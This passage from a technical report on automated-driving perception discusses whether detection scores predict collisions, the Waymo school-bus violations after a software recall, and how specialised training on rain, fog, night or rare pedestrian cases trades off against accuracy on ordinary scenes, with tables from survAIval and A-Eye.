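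There is some evidence that better scores go with safer driving. In an earlier simulation by Liao and colleagues, in which the vehicle acted on its own detections, the collision rate correlated more strongly with a score that rewards covering the near side of objects (0.93 in absolute value) than with mAP (0.70). This supports the choice of score, but again only in simulation.

The 2026 paper also estimates the effect on real accidents. It converts a 7.5-point improvement in ego-centric mAP, achieved by adding roadside sensors, into 2.81 fewer collisions a year at one junction. The conversion assumes a linear relationship between a detector's score and the number of collisions. For the variation in collisions, it uses the random fluctuation expected from year to year, which is unrelated to how good the detector is. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and the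 result should not count as evidence that better scores prevent accidents.

It can be hard to tell on real roads whether even a targeted fix has worked. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed its vehicles now handled such scenes better than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation on 12 January 2026, its 24th (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

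Waymo and the district had also discussed collecting data on the buses' light patterns, according to a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. A-Eye tests this kind of targeted collection in simulation. Some of the robotaxis slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on, which suggests that the fault may have been in the decision rather than in perception, so the violations do not show that such data fail to help. The total also includes violations from before the update. Determining whether the update helped would require Waymo to publish how many stopped school buses its vehicles met before and after it.

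### What happens to ordinary scenes?

Training that focuses on unusual scenes can make a network worse at ordinary ones. In *survAIval*, Kowol and colleagues further trained copies of their clear-weather network, each on 2,100 images of a single condition (rain, fog or night), and another copy on all three conditions.

| Further training on | Pedestrian IoU there, before (%) | Pedestrian IoU there, after (%) | Pedestrian IoU, clear scenes, after (%) | mIoU, clear scenes, after (%) |
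|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 36.8 | 48.5 | 37.9 | 60.6 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| Night | 6.3 | 40.2 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| All three | 12.3 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 65.7 |

Before further training, the network had a pedestrian IoU of 48.7% and an mIoU of 75.9% on clear scenes. Training it on the fog images made it nearly useless on those scenes. Training on a mix of the three conditions did much less damage, though mIoU on clear scenes still fell by 10 points.

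Kowol and colleagues suggest keeping several specialised networks and switching between them. In six hours of simulated driving in bad weather, the specialised networks led to one intervention and the mixed network to seven. They advise caution because there were so few events. A vehicle would also have to recognise the conditions reliably, since the fog network would be dangerous in sunshine.

Milder changes to training reduced performance much less. In A-Eye, training on corner cases as well as ordinary images lowered mIoU on ordinary scenes by 0.9 points compared with the original network. Pedestrian IoU on those scenes was 4.4 points higher than the original network's but 2.0 points lower than the control's. The safety-adapted loss lowered recall for non-critical pedestrians by less than one point.

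Such a loss can be worth accepting. In the invented example from the previous section, a person lying on an unlit road caused 50 times as much risk per kilometre as a pedestrian at a crossing. If training halved the failure rate for the person on the road, the failure rate at the crossing would have to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 26 in 10,000 to cancel the benefit.

A fall in IoU does not show whether that has happened. To rule out a failure rate of 26 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a team would need about 1,150 independent encounters at crossings with no misses. The ordinary test set in A-Eye had 21 scenes.
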